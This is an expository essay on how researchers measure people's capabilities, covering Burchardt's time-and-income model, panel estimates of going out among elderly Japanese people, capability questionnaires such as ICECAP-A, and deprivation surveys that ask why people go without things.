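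Comparing disabled and non-disabled people works only if the two groups are alike in other respects. If poor families have more injuries and illnesses, some of the gap will be due to poverty and would remain if the disability disappeared. The benchmark may also be low. In a village where hardly any girls go to school, a disabled girl will seem to lose little by staying at home. Dubois and Trani consider achieved functionings easy to measure this way, but not freedom, because measuring freedom requires identifying people's potential choices in a changing environment.

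Another approach measures the disadvantage in money. The economist Wiebke Kuklys applied this to the capabilities of disabled people in the UK in a 2005 book. The approach extends the equivalence scales that economists use to adjust income for household size. A family of four needs more money than a single person to live equally well, and a disabled person may need more than a non-disabled one.

Burchardt estimated the extra cost of disability by comparing standards of living, measured partly by an index of consumer durables. Suppose households with a disabled member and £320 a week own about as many durable goods as other households with £250. The disability then costs £70 a week. If the poverty line is £200, a disabled person with £230 is above it, but subtracting the extra cost leaves her with £160, which is below it.

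The calculation treats two households as equally well off if they own the same goods, which assumes that they want those goods equally. If disabled people would rather spend money on outings than on a dishwasher, the method will count that preference as an extra cost of disability. It also covers only disadvantages that money can offset. An employer who refuses to hire a wheelchair user removes an option from her capability set, but her extra heating and taxi costs don't reflect that refusal.

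### Combinations of time and income

A researcher can calculate what a person's own resources would allow instead of comparing achievements. Tania Burchardt (2006) did this for time and income in *Modelling the capability to be free of time and income poverty*. The paper starts with two women, Anita and Bhimla, who both have very little free time and incomes above the poverty line. Anita and her partner both earn professional salaries, so she could stop work without becoming poor. Bhimla is a lone parent whose wages are her family's only income. Their achievements are the same, but only Anita could have both enough time and enough money.

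The model begins with a person's resources, which include 24 hours a day, her skills, her savings, any relatives who will help and any benefits she can claim. It then lists her responsibilities, such as sleeping, washing and looking after children. A division of her time is feasible if it lets her meet those responsibilities, either by doing the work herself or by earning enough to pay someone else. Each feasible division leaves her with some free time and some disposable income, and all these pairs form her capability set for time and income.

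Burchardt illustrates this with four people who each have 98 hours a week left after personal care. The low-paid earn £15 an hour, which is also the price of paid care, and the high-paid earn £30. Anyone without a job receives £100 a week. The last two columns below use poverty lines of £196 and 27 hours a week, close to those Burchardt calculated for the UK in 2000.

| Person | Hourly wage | Caring duties | Most free time with at least £196 | Most income with at least 27 hours free |
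|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | None | 91 hours | £2,130 |
| B | £15 | None | 85 hours | £1,065 |
| C | £30 | 70 hours | 56 hours | £1,080 |
| D | £15 | 70 hours | 15 hours | £100 |

C can buy two hours of care with every hour she works, so 35 hours of work pay for all 70 hours of care, and she can use the rest of her time as she chooses. D gains no time by hiring a carer, because an hour of care costs her an hour's wages. To reach £196, she has to work about 13 hours on top of the 70 she spends caring. That leaves her only 15 hours, so no allocation of her time gives her both enough money and enough free time.

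The set does not depend on what D wants or how she actually spends the week, which is a considerable advantage over methods that infer options from achievements. Using actual time use from the UK Time Use Survey of 2000, Burchardt found that 1.6 per cent of working-age people were short of both time and money, 10.2 per cent were short only of time and 19.9 per cent only of money, but some of them could have lived differently, as Anita could.

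She later simulated other ways that people in the same survey could divide their time. CASE's *annual report 2008* (2008), from the Centre for Analysis of Social Exclusion at the London School of Economics, gives the results. However they divided their time, 2.4 per cent of working-age people could not both keep their income above a low poverty line and meet their basic responsibilities. The figure was 10 per cent for children and between 42 and 56 per cent for lone parents.

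*Time, income and substantive freedom* (Burchardt, 2010) measures the size of people's capability sets by the level and range of the combinations of time and income feasible for them. Having few qualifications, having more or younger children, being single and being disabled were each independently associated with a smaller set.

These results depend on how much care and rest the researcher thinks people need. Time diaries count optional activities, such as a long bath, as personal care. Burchardt proposed setting minimums relative to what people typically do, for example at half the median time that non-disabled adults spend on personal care. For Australia, the philosopher Robert Goodin and his colleagues set the minimum at 57.9 hours a week, one standard deviation below the average of 69.6 hours. Both rules bring other people's behaviour back into the calculation as a standard for what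 a person could manage with. A lower minimum makes everyone's measured capability set larger, even when their circumstances are the same.

Wages raise a similar issue, since a woman without a job has no wage. In her 2005 study, Burchardt estimated full-time earnings with a Heckman selection model, which uses the wages of people in work to predict what people would earn, and tries to correct for how workers differ from everyone else. The prediction assumes that a woman outside the labour market could earn what similar women earn, but she may have been turned down for those jobs, or she may know that the only employer nearby wants night workers. Burchardt also holds the wider economy constant, including the demand for labour and the supply of flexible jobs. That is reasonable for one person, but Basu's problem returns if thousands of lone parents look for work at once.

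The model also counts the resources of other adults in the household as available to the person. It therefore overstates the options of a woman whose husband keeps his salary to himself or will not look after the children. These errors all make capability sets too large, so the model could underestimate the share of lone parents with no feasible allocation. Minimums that were too strict would have the opposite effect.

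Burchardt's 2005 study shows a useful way to check such predictions. She predicted whether people were capable of full-time employment and compared the result with what they said they wanted. If the model predicts that a jobless man could work and he says he doesn't want to, his answer fits the prediction that he has a choice. If he says he does want to, the model has probably missed a restriction.

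### The same person on different days

Two people with the same age, income and health may still differ in ways that no survey records. In *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026) reduce this problem with panel data, which follow the same people over time. They studied elderly people in Japan, who sometimes went out and sometimes stayed at home.

A fixed-effects model compares each person with herself. In its simplest form it is

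welfare = a + t × going out + noise,

where a is a constant that differs from person to person and t is the average change in welfare from going out. Suppose the survey records four days for each of two people.

| | Days out | Welfare when out | Days at home | Welfare at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Bunta | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Average welfare is 7.25 across all days out and 4.75 across all days at home, so going out appears to add 2.5. Most of this difference arises because Aiko, who is happier wherever she is, goes out more. The fixed-effects estimate is only 1, which is how much each person gains by going out.

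Gotoh and Kambayashi interpret the estimate as a counterfactual. For a day when Aiko went out, it estimates how much worse off she would have been at home. They can then value both the option she took and the one she did not, and so evaluate the size of the capability set. They call the welfare gap between the two options "unfreedom". The name makes sense if someone finds staying in so miserable that she has no real alternative to going out, or the reverse.

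Interpreting the gap also requires knowing the value of the options. A man whose welfare is 2 whether he goes out or stays in has no unfreedom on this measure, but both his options are poor. A large gap may also reflect only a strong preference. A keen gardener with a comfortable flat might be miserable indoors, although nobody stops her from staying there.

Comparing a person with herself removes only the differences that stay constant. If Aiko stayed at home on the one day she had a cold, her welfare of 7 reflects both the cold and staying in. If she had been well, she might have enjoyed the day at home as much as a day out, and the true gap would be zero. The method assumes that she had the same options on all four days and would have got the same welfare from them. This is a strong assumption for old people whose health comes and goes.

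People who never go out present a harder problem. If a third person, Chie, is at home on every day of the survey, her data allow no comparison between the two options, and the estimate of t comes entirely from people like Aiko and Bunta. Applying it to her assumes that an outing would benefit her as much as them. It also assumes that she could go out at all, which is the main question in a study of her capability.

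The same team had earlier surveyed disabled people, people receiving support or care, and people over 65 in a Japanese suburb (Kambayashi, Gotoh and colleagues 2022, *An Application of Capability Approach to Data about Going-Out/Staying-Home Activities (2)*). One aim of the work is to find a better basis than household spending for deciding who should be eligible for social support, which requires comparing whole groups (Gotoh and Kambayashi 2023, *What the Welfare State Left Behind*).

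In the 2026 study, Gotoh and Kambayashi combined their estimates into group measures using several rules, ranging from utilitarian to Rawlsian, and found that the ranking of the groups varied significantly with the rule. Suppose, for example, that the capability sets of three people in one group are worth 9, 9 and 3, and those of three people in another are each worth 6. A utilitarian rule that averages the values ranks the first group higher, by 7 to 6, while a Rawlsian rule, based on the worst-off member, ranks the second higher, by 6 to 3. A government that supports the group with the least capability would therefore help the second group under the utilitarian rule and the first under the Rawlsian rule, even if every estimate were exact.

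## Questionnaires that ask people what they can do

The survey team could ask Chie, who always stayed at home, whether she is able to go out. Her answer would cover options she has never taken, and the team would not need a comparable person, a wage estimate or a bus route that closed without warning. But her answer is useful only if she knows what she could do and understands "could" as the researchers meant it.

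A question about capability may differ from one about functioning by only a word or two. The examples below come from a British survey reported in *The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) and from later health questionnaires.

| Topic | Functioning | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing people | "Do you normally meet up with friends or family for a drink …?" | "Are you able to meet socially with friends and relatives?" |
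| Respect | "I respect, value and appreciate people around me" | "I am able to respect, value and appreciate people around me" |
| Enjoyment | "Have you recently been enjoying your recreational activities?" | "I can have a lot of enjoyment and pleasure" |

Someone who likes solitude could answer no to the first question about seeing people and yes to the second. The two questions about respect are less useful, because it is hard to imagine what it would mean to be able to respect one's neighbours but not do so. Most people will probably give the same answer to both questions.

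### The search for capability questions

The economist Paul Anand and the philosopher Martin van Hees asked British adults about both capability and functioning in seven areas of life. According to *Exploring Well-Being and Its Correlates among Young Men Using Sen's Capability Approach*, answers about capability and functioning were significantly related in every area. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with higher incomes were less satisfied with their capabilities overall. Richer people are unlikely to have fewer options, so they were probably judging theirs by a higher standard. Other researchers put the same questions to 483 Belgian students, who rated most of their capabilities above the matching functionings, but not happiness or personal integrity.

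Anand then looked for more direct evidence in existing household surveys. *The measurement of capabilities* (Anand, Santos and Smith, 2008) identifies several kinds of survey question that could provide it. Some are about opportunities, abilities or constraints, such as whether a person has the use of a car when she needs one, or whether anything prevents her from moving home. Others are about why a person goes without something. A third kind records only a functioning, such as having been assaulted, and the researcher assumes that everyone would avoid it if they could. Sen made the same kind of assumption about life expectancy.

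Anand's group compared the existing surveys with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and found large gaps in the surveys. The group therefore wrote new questions and ended up with more than 60 indicators. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,048 British adults online in February 2005, using a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes.

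Many of the indicators concern options, such as whether respondents agree with the statement "I am free to practice my religion as I want to". Others record what people do or feel, such as how often they use their imagination or whether they have recently lost sleep over worry. A woman may be able to use her imagination more often than she does, so the instrument mixes capability with functioning.

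Anand and colleagues used the indicators to predict life satisfaction. After they dropped the weakest, 17 were significant at the 5 per cent level, and the model explained 54 per cent of the variation. People who had experienced racial discrimination at work were about half a point less satisfied on a seven-point scale. Only three indicators were significant for both men and women: having a clear plan for one's life, playing a useful part in things and not feeling worthless.

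These results suggest that the indicators cover things people care about, but are weak evidence that they measure people's options. Feeling worthless is close to being dissatisfied with life, and Anand and colleagues point out that several items came originally from research on mental health. A cheerful person may also give favourable answers to every question. People who expected more racial discrimination at work were slightly more satisfied, other things being equal, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Anand and colleagues suggest that these people may have been comparing their lives with their own past, or with the lives of relatives in another country.

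One of the six groups in the survey, about 8 per cent of the sample, scored badly on almost everything. It was the youngest and poorest group, and over half its members had health problems that limited their activities. Personality helped to predict which group a person belonged to, but in their 2008 chapter Anand and colleagues could not tell whether personality affects people's opportunities or only how people describe those opportunities.

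Sixty questions are too many for most studies. Lorgelly, Lorimer and colleagues (2015), in *Operationalising the Capability Approach as an Outcome Measure in Public Health*, reduced them to 18, in a questionnaire called OCAP-18. They held five focus groups and 17 interviews in Glasgow, where some people had difficulty with the language of capability. They then removed questions that overlapped or that measured functioning, and reworded others, for example changing "I respect" to "I am able to respect". In a sample of 198 people, the average score was 12.4 out of 18. The scores were highly correlated with a standard measure of health. This could be because illness takes away options, or because people were still mostly describing how they live rather than what they can do.

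### ICECAP-A and OxCAP-MH

Health economists have a practical reason for wanting such measures. They usually judge a treatment by how much it improves health for the money, but a home carer, for instance, may make someone more independent without making her any healthier. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, is meant to capture such benefits. Its developers chose five topics after interviewing members of the public in England:

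- stability: feeling settled and secure
- attachment: love, friendship and support
- autonomy: being independent
- achievement: achieving and progressing in life
- enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure

*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the ICECAP-A items use the phrases "I am able to" and "I can have". Each item offers four levels, which for autonomy range from complete independence to none. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers has a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). The weights used for scoring come from a survey in which members of the British public picked the best and worst features of hypothetical sets of answers.

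Researchers have since used ICECAP-A in many countries. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* (2025) reports a national survey in China, using a translation that replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness" to suit local usage. No Chinese weights existed, so the study used the British ones, which meant scoring answers about kindness by the value British people place on love and friendship.

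OxCAP-MH is a 16-item questionnaire for mental health research. It is related to Anand's programme, which supported health economists in Glasgow and Oxford, according to the Open University's *The Capabilities Measurement Project*. *Comparison of capability and health-related quality of life instruments*, which covers its use with people who have schizophrenia or depression, lists its topics. They include suitable housing, safety, discrimination, friendship, freedom of expression and access to interesting activities or work. Each answer earns between 1 and 5 points, and the formula in *Does the relative importance of the OxCAP-MH's capability items differ* converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

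score = 100 × (total − 16)/64.

A person who gives the second-best answer to every question has a total of 64 and a score of 75. All items count equally, so moving from the best answer to the worst on any one of them lowers the score by 6.25 points. The item about losing sleep over worry measures a functioning, but it affects the score as much as the item about being able to meet friends. Equal weights are simple, but choosing them is as much a value judgement as using the British public's weights for ICECAP-A.

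### What people think about as they answer

For *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (2013), Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues held think-aloud interviews with 34 people in the UK, who said what they were thinking as they filled in both ICECAP-A and EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire. Four raters searched the transcripts for errors, such as misunderstanding a question or choosing an answer that did not match the person's account. They also noted "struggles", where someone had difficulty but reached a suitable answer.

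| | ICECAP-A | EQ-5D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 170 | 204 |
| Errors | 6 (3.5%) | 12 (5.9%) |
| Struggles | 10 (5.9%) | 3 (1.5%) |

Some people were clearly thinking about their options. One woman reported full capability for love and friendship, then explained that she was "picky and choosy" and did not always want company. A man who described himself as fully independent said that he could cook, wash and iron but would hate to have to.

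Others were unsure what the words meant. One man wondered whether "I can have" love and friendship meant that he would like some. Another thought "can" might mean that he deserved them, then ignored the word and reported how much he had. A third participant asked whether "independent" referred to money, since nobody who is married is ever completely independent financially.

The low error rate may understate how often people misread the questions. Al-Janabi and colleagues write that many participants read the questions in terms of their functioning, yet the raters recorded only two errors of comprehension and one of judgement on ICECAP-A. Raters can detect this misreading only if participants' answers reveal it, and someone who is thinking about what she does, rather than what she can do, may still sound sensible. The study shows that some people answer about their options, but it does not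 establish how many.

The wording of these questionnaires is still unsettled. *Stakeholder and end-user perspectives to refine the Context-sensitive Positive Health Questionnaire* (2026) describes a new health questionnaire in which "I am able to enjoy my life" became "I can enjoy". The new version is shorter, but it uses "can", the word that confused people in the British interviews.

In *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia*, Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026) tested capability questions in a harder setting, interviewing 23 people with dementia in Ireland. They used two other questionnaires from the ICECAP family (ICECAP-O, for older people, and ICECAP-SCM, for people near the end of life) and two that focus on health.

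| Questionnaire | Type | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-O | Capability | 21 of 115 answers | 18.3% |
| ICECAP-SCM | Capability | 22 of 161 | 13.7% |
| QoL-AD | Health | 25 of 299 | 8.4% |
| AQoL-4D | Health | 14 of 276 | 5.1% |

About half of the errors were failures to understand the question, and only 5 per cent were failures of memory. Kinchin and colleagues attribute the higher error rates for capability partly to abstract ideas and partly to the difficulty of telling capability from functioning.

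Abstract ideas seem to have caused most of the errors. The item about "doing things that make you feel valued" produced 13 of the 21 errors on ICECAP-O, and the item about dignity produced 9 of the 22 on ICECAP-SCM. Without those two items, the error rates fall to 8.7 and 9.4 per cent. Leaving out the hardest item of QoL-AD lowers its rate to 7.2 per cent, so the remaining gap between it and the two ICECAP measures is small. A person who asks what dignity is would have the same trouble if the question were whether she has it, rather than whether she can have it.

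### Two answers from the same person

Researchers can also ask the same people both what they are able to do and what they actually do, then compare the answers. The questionnaire in Al-Janabi's *Do capability and functioning differ?* (2017) had two rows of answers for each ICECAP-A topic, one for each question. It went to relatives of people who had had meningitis, and 943 of them completed a total of 4,637 pairs of answers.

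| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability higher than functioning | 572 | 12% |
| Both equal | 3,977 | 86% |
| Functioning higher than capability | 88 | 2% |

Among those who completed every pair, 34 per cent reported at least one area of life in which they could do more than they did. The gap was most common for achievement (17.1 per cent) and least common for attachment (8.3 per cent).

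Nobody does more than she is able to do, so the 88 pairs in which functioning exceeds capability must be mistakes. If people are equally likely to make the opposite mistake, about 88 of the 572 pairs in which capability exceeds functioning are also mistakes, which leaves genuine gaps in roughly 10 per cent of pairs.

Much of the 86 per cent agreement was unavoidable, so it is weak evidence that most people treated the two questions as one. A person who is already completely independent cannot report that she could be more so, and just over half of the functioning answers were at the top level. When answers were below that level, people reported a gap about a quarter of the time. This ceiling also explains the contrast between topics. Far more people had the top level of attachment than of achievement, but among those below the top, similar shares reported a gap: 29 per cent for attachment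 and 26 per cent for achievement.

The questionnaire's layout probably helped people see the difference, as Al-Janabi acknowledges. ICECAP-A itself has only one row of answers, and people who can separate the two ideas when they see them together may not do so otherwise.

Suppose a survey team asks hungry women whether they eat enough and whether they are able to eat enough, and they all answer no to the first question. Whether a woman's second answer matches her first or differs from it, the result can have more than one explanation.

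| Woman | Truly able to eat enough? | Her answer to "able to" | Her two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too poor to buy food | No | No | Agree |
| Fasting, but takes "able to" to mean "do" | Yes | No | Agree |
| Fasting | Yes | Yes | Differ |
| Ill, but thinks of herself when healthy | No | Yes | Differ |
| In-laws decide what she eats, but she calls it her choice | No | Yes | Differ |

If everyone in a survey gave the same answer about what they can do as about what they actually do, the capability question would add no information. Researchers would not know whether people had no better options, had already taken the best ones or had reported their behaviour twice. Differing answers show that people distinguish between the questions, but the extra options they report may not exist. Al-Janabi did not ask people why they did less than they could, so the survey cannot distinguish people who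 chose to do less from people who felt held back.

Comparing these questionnaires with other questions about freedom gives only limited evidence that they measure capability. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* found that ICECAP-A answers were more closely related to such questions than measures of happiness and health were, but the difference was generally small and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

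A more decisive test would change people's options without changing their behaviour. The first coronavirus lockdowns came close to this for some people. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* had adults in the UK, Australia and the Netherlands complete ICECAP-A for February 2020, for April 2020 under restrictions, and for the present. Most people lost options and changed their behaviour, so a lower score for April could reflect either. But people who preferred to stay at home in both months would have lost only options. If they also reported less independence in April, they were probably thinking about what they could do, unless worry about the virus affected their answers.

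### What counts as being able

Even people who understand the question may disagree about which obstacles to count. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capability, which is what a person is capable of in herself, from combined capability, which also requires suitable external conditions. In the think-aloud interviews, some participants treated their families as a constraint on their independence, while others saw family life as something they had chosen. Participants also had different periods in mind. Someone who thinks about her potential over the next ten years will usually report more capability than someone who thinks about this week, because obstacles can disappear in that time.

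This may explain why people in poor health in Al-Janabi's survey were more likely than healthy people to report that they could do more than they did (14.7 against 5.4 per cent for autonomy, and 18.6 against 7.8 per cent for enjoyment). Part of the difference is again due to the ceiling, since healthy people were more often at the top already. Al-Janabi also suggests that people who are ill may remember what they used to do and see their abilities as separate from their present circumstances. On Sen's definition this is a mistake, because an illness that prevents someone from living independently restricts their capability.

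Graduates reported more gaps too. For stability, 16.6 per cent of people with a degree reported a gap, compared with 7.9 per cent of those without. The ceiling cannot explain this, because the two groups reported very similar functionings. Education may give people more options to turn down, or it may make them better at telling two similar questions apart. Al-Janabi suggests that spending on education may look more attractive if the aim is to raise capability, and spending on health care if the aim is to raise functioning. But if graduates are merely more careful readers, some of the apparent benefit of education is an error in the survey.

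Defenders of self-report answer that economists already depend on it. Anand, Santos and Smith point out that income figures in household surveys are also self-reported, and that respondents have little reason to misrepresent their capabilities. They add that some capabilities are partly subjective, since how safe a person feels depends on her attitude to risk as well as on the local crime rate. The comparison with income is fair on dishonesty, but people interpret "able to" differently, while a pound is the same unit for everyone. Al-Janabi and colleagues make the more useful suggestion of telling respondents which period and constraints to consider. They also expect concrete questions, such as whether someone can walk to the shops, to cause less trouble than questions about achievement.

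### Adaptive preferences as a source of survey error

In principle, adaptation is less of a threat to capability questions than to reports of happiness. Sen's contented man who cannot move about will say he is happy, but he can truthfully answer that he is unable to leave the house. Adaptation causes an error in that answer only if it has also changed his beliefs about his options or his idea of what counts as being able.

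In the think-aloud interviews, the man who could cook but hated to judged his health by a changed standard. He was 77 and had to sit down for five minutes in every half hour, but he reported no problems with mobility on the health questionnaire because he was doing well for his age. One of the questions in OxCAP-MH invites the same comparison by asking whether people's health affects their activities "compared to most people your age". Housebound people could truthfully answer that it does not if most people their age were housebound too.

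Al-Janabi and colleagues found a different kind of adaptation in responses to ICECAP-A. Older participants took "achievement" to mean good health, hobbies and family, while younger ones thought of careers and degrees. The researchers consider this less worrying because the participants had redefined the word without lowering their standards. That is reasonable for someone who has had the career she wanted. But a woman of 60 who stopped thinking about work after employers kept rejecting her may also report that she can achieve everything she wants to, and her answer would then hide her lack of job opportunities.

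Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, looked for adaptation in the pattern of answers that 6,845 people gave to ICECAP-A in an international survey. They tested whether the five answers were related to overall capability in the same way in different groups, such as healthy people and people with arthritis, cancer or depression. If patients had adapted in only one area, say by expecting less enjoyment, their answers on enjoyment would be higher than expected from their other answers. They found no such distortion large enough to prevent comparing average scores between groups defined by age, sex, education or health.

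The test cannot detect adaptation that affects every answer equally. Suppose arthritis lowers a woman's true capability by one level on all five topics, but she has become used to it and raises all five answers by half a level. Her answers are consistent with one another, so she looks like someone with a milder illness. Ubels and Schlander accept that passing the test is not evidence against adapted preferences. They also note that the test requires a comparison group whose own answers are free of adaptation, and nobody has settled how to choose one. Even healthy people, the obvious candidates, may have adapted to constraints other than illness, like the woman whose in-laws decide what she eats.

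Anand and colleagues argue more modestly that, as long as adaptation is neither instant nor complete, a change in people's capabilities should still show up in how satisfied they say they are. The same reasoning would apply to reports of capability. It supports using questionnaires to follow the same people through a change, such as a new treatment, more than using them to compare people who have lived with different restrictions all their lives.

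### Options people have never tried

A woman who has never looked for a job may not know whether anyone would hire her, so her answer to a question about whether she could work is a prediction. She may say she can't because she has heard that employers reject people like her, when a shop nearby would hire her. Or she may say she could find work at any time, not knowing that nobody will employ a person who needs to leave at three. She could make either mistake even if the question was clear and she answered it honestly.

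In *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) had people complete ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, and found moderate consistency, somewhat lower than for the health questionnaire. Repeating the questions does little to show whether the answers are correct, because a mistaken belief about one's options can easily last two weeks.

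Specific abilities are easier to check. If someone reports that she can climb stairs, an observer can watch her try and compare the result with how often she climbs them at home. Disability researchers draw a similar distinction between capacity and performance, but *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning* (2025), a door-to-door screening study, notes that few clinical studies have compared the two directly. For broader capabilities such as finding work or making friends, the closest equivalent would be to follow people who report having an option they haven't tried until some of them try it, and see whether they succeed. But those who try are likely to be the ones with the best chance of succeeding.

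## Surveys that ask why people go without

Some surveys ask people why they lack something, such as a car or a job. Respondents can then answer about the life they actually lead instead of predicting what they could do. This is the most direct way to separate "could not" from "did not want to", and social scientists have used it for over forty years.

### Enforced lack

In 1979 the sociologist Peter Townsend measured poverty in Britain partly by counting what people did without, including a cooked breakfast. David Piachaud objected that some people skip a cooked breakfast by choice. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley took account of this in a 1983 survey and defined poverty as "an enforced lack of socially perceived necessities". A lack is enforced when a person wants something but cannot afford it.

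Dunn and Saunders describe how these surveys work in *'The Rise of Mass Poverty'?*. Focus groups help to draw up a list of possessions and activities, and survey respondents vote on which are necessities. An item counts as a necessity if it gets at least half the votes. For each item, people then say whether they have it, don't have it and don't want it, or don't have it and can't afford it. Each "can't afford" answer scores one point, and researchers usually treat anyone with three or more points as poor.

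On this measure, British poverty rose from 14 per cent in 1983 to 30 per cent in 2012, but the researchers changed the list of items between surveys. When Dunn and Saunders kept only the items that appeared in the 1983, 1999 and 2012 surveys, plus newly invented ones, the poverty rate fell by more than half.

The European Union's official deprivation statistics also rely on enforced lack. Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, give the list of nine items that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, used at the time. A household that could not afford three or more of them counted as materially deprived. (Eurostat has since revised the list.) Suppose Maria, who lives alone, gives these answers:

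| Item | Maria's answer | Enforced lack | Any absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week's holiday each year | Can't afford | 1 | 1 |
| Paying an unexpected bill | Can't afford | 1 | 1 |
| Car | Don't have, don't want | 0 | 1 |
| Colour television | Don't have, don't want | 0 | 1 |
| Telephone, washing machine, warm home, regular proper meals, no arrears | Has all five | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a survey asks Maria why she has no car, and she answers that she doesn't want one. She is classified as not deprived, but she would have been classified as deprived if she had said she couldn't afford one. If a car has always been far beyond her means and she stopped thinking about one years ago, both answers are true, but she can give only one.

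This is a serious flaw for a study of capability, because "don't want" covers both people who could buy a car but would rather not and people like Maria, whose capability set has never included one. Even if everybody answers honestly, the question counts unmet wants and misses options that people lack but do not want. Eurostat's items on holidays, meals and unexpected bills partly avoid the problem because they concern what a household can afford, regardless of what it wants.

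### More reasons than money

Lack of money is only one kind of restriction. *Inequality, disadvantage and the capability approach* (Hick, 2018) defines multiple deprivation more broadly, as "the enforced experience of low living standards", which could include the effects of illness or isolation.

Since May 2008, interviewers for Britain's Family Resources Survey have offered pensioners eight possible reasons for going without something, and they can give more than one. In *Using the new Family Resources Survey question block to measure material deprivation*, McKay (2010) analysed the first year's answers. The figures below are for pensioners who did not take an annual holiday. Incomes are adjusted for household size and exclude disability benefits, which compensate for extra costs.

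| Reason for not taking a holiday | Times given | Median weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| No money for it | 891 | £285 |
| Not a priority on current income | 542 | £301 |
| Health or disability | 1,146 | £321 |
| Too much trouble or too tiring | 506 | £336 |
| Nobody to go with or to help | 243 | £308 |
| Not wanted | 238 | £344 |
| Not relevant | 30 | £339 |
| Other | 227 | £352 |

Pensioners who went without things blamed their health more often than their finances. If the only options were "can't afford" and "don't want", a man with enough money and bad arthritis would have no accurate answer. Health also came up more often than money among the few pensioners (1 per cent) who did not have a filling meal every day. They mentioned health 24 times, trouble or tiredness 22 times, lack of money 18 times and not wanting one 6 times. Asking only about money would have missed most of these restrictions.

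Pensioners lacked an average of 1.4 of the survey's 15 items. They lacked 0.5 because they could not afford them, and 1.3 counting every reason except "not wanted" and "not relevant". So lack of money explains about a third of what they went without, and lack of interest explains very little.

The answer "Not a priority on current income" is harder to classify. A pensioner with £400 to spare might be able to afford either a holiday or a new cooker. Her capability set includes each option but not the combination. If she buys the cooker, she goes without a holiday partly because of her income and partly because of her preferences. Questions about single items cannot show which combinations people could afford.

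### Whether to believe the answers

The incomes in the table suggest that the answers are informative, since pensioners who blame money are the poorest. But those who say they don't want a holiday still have a median income £32 a week lower than the £376 of those who take one. Some of them may have lost interest because they could never afford to go, although they could also be older or frailer.

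In *Poverty or preference*, McKay (2004) used two British surveys from 1999 to show that some social groups are more likely than others to say they go without things by choice. Older people, for example, are less likely than younger people on the same income to say that they cannot afford things.

Older people are also less likely to call themselves poor. McKay and Collard (2003), in *Developing Deprivation Questions for the Family Resources Survey*, examined a 1999 survey of 1,534 people. Among those in the bottom third of incomes, 75 per cent of people aged 65 or over said they were never poor, compared with 35 to 51 per cent in younger age groups. McKay and Collard suggest that older people may be reluctant to admit to poverty, or may compare themselves with others their own age. Either tendency would also lead them to say they don't want things that they actually can't afford.

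An answer of "can't afford" may also reflect a preference. McKay (2004) found that families who could not afford two or more necessities always had some items that the public did not consider necessary, and often had many. He concluded that they were choosing to buy other things. Possessions alone are limited evidence for this, since a family may have bought them before losing a job or received them as gifts.

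Dunn and Saunders found a related pattern in the 1983 survey. For 32 of 35 items, people who said they could not afford the item were less likely to consider it a necessity. They may have spent their money on things that mattered more to them, or come to see the item as unnecessary because they had to live without it.

If both answers are unreliable, one could ignore the reasons and count everything people lack. McKay argued in 2004 that this works just as well, and his later data on pensioners give some support. The logarithm of income had a correlation of −0.18 with the number of items pensioners lacked for want of money and −0.23 with the number they lacked for any reason. But income is a poor standard for judging questions about reasons, because they were meant to find restrictions that income does not show.

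Hick (2013), in *Poverty, preference or pensioners?*, reached the opposite conclusion using the British Household Panel Survey. Asking people why they went without an item made the deprivation index more consistent. It also brought the index closer to people's own sense of being deprived and to most of the more objective measures of hardship. The exceptions were ill health and, in one of two tests, income. Hick attributes these partly to the large number of older people among the sick and the poor.

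The agreement with more objective measures is better evidence than the agreement with people's own reports of feeling deprived. A pensioner who is too proud to say she can't afford a holiday may also be too proud to say she feels deprived, so her two answers could agree and both be wrong.

Another worry is that people adapt to poverty the longer they stay poor. According to Crettaz and Suter, the sociologist Björn Halleröd used Swedish data in 2006 to show that adaptive preferences still affect answers to deprivation questions. Crettaz and Suter looked for the same effect in Switzerland, among more than 1,300 Swiss-born citizens whose incomes they could trace from 2006 to 2010. If people adapt, someone who has been poor for four years should be less likely to say "can't afford" than someone who has been poor for one year, even if both have the same income now and lack the same number of items.

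Crettaz and Suter found that adaptation affected many subjective indicators, to very different degrees. It had little effect on Townsend's count of everything people lack, as one would expect, because the count ignores their reasons. It also had little effect on Halleröd's index, which adds up the "can't afford" answers, weighting each item by the share of the public who consider it necessary. Adaptation therefore does not distort every measure based on stated reasons. General life satisfaction was also little affected, which is surprising given Sen's argument that poor people learn to be content.

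The Swiss study provides less evidence about lasting poverty, because only 1.8 per cent of the sample, about 23 people, were poor in all five years, and five years is short compared with a lifetime of going without. Preferences might also affect income, since someone who wants little may be happy to stay in a badly paid job.

Even a sincere answer of "don't want" may change over time. In 1999, 56 per cent of British respondents said that they neither had nor wanted internet access, and by 2012 only 9 per cent said so. Most of this change probably had little to do with poverty. The internet had become more useful and more of daily life depended on it, so people who truthfully said in 1999 that they didn't want it would have answered differently later.

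### How much non-employment is voluntary

In *Constraint and Opportunity* (2002), Burchardt and Le Grand estimated how much non-employment in Britain was voluntary. They used interviews from 1998 and 1999 with 2,798 men aged 16 to 64 and 3,009 women aged 16 to 59. The non-employed included students, carers and people who had retired early as well as the unemployed.

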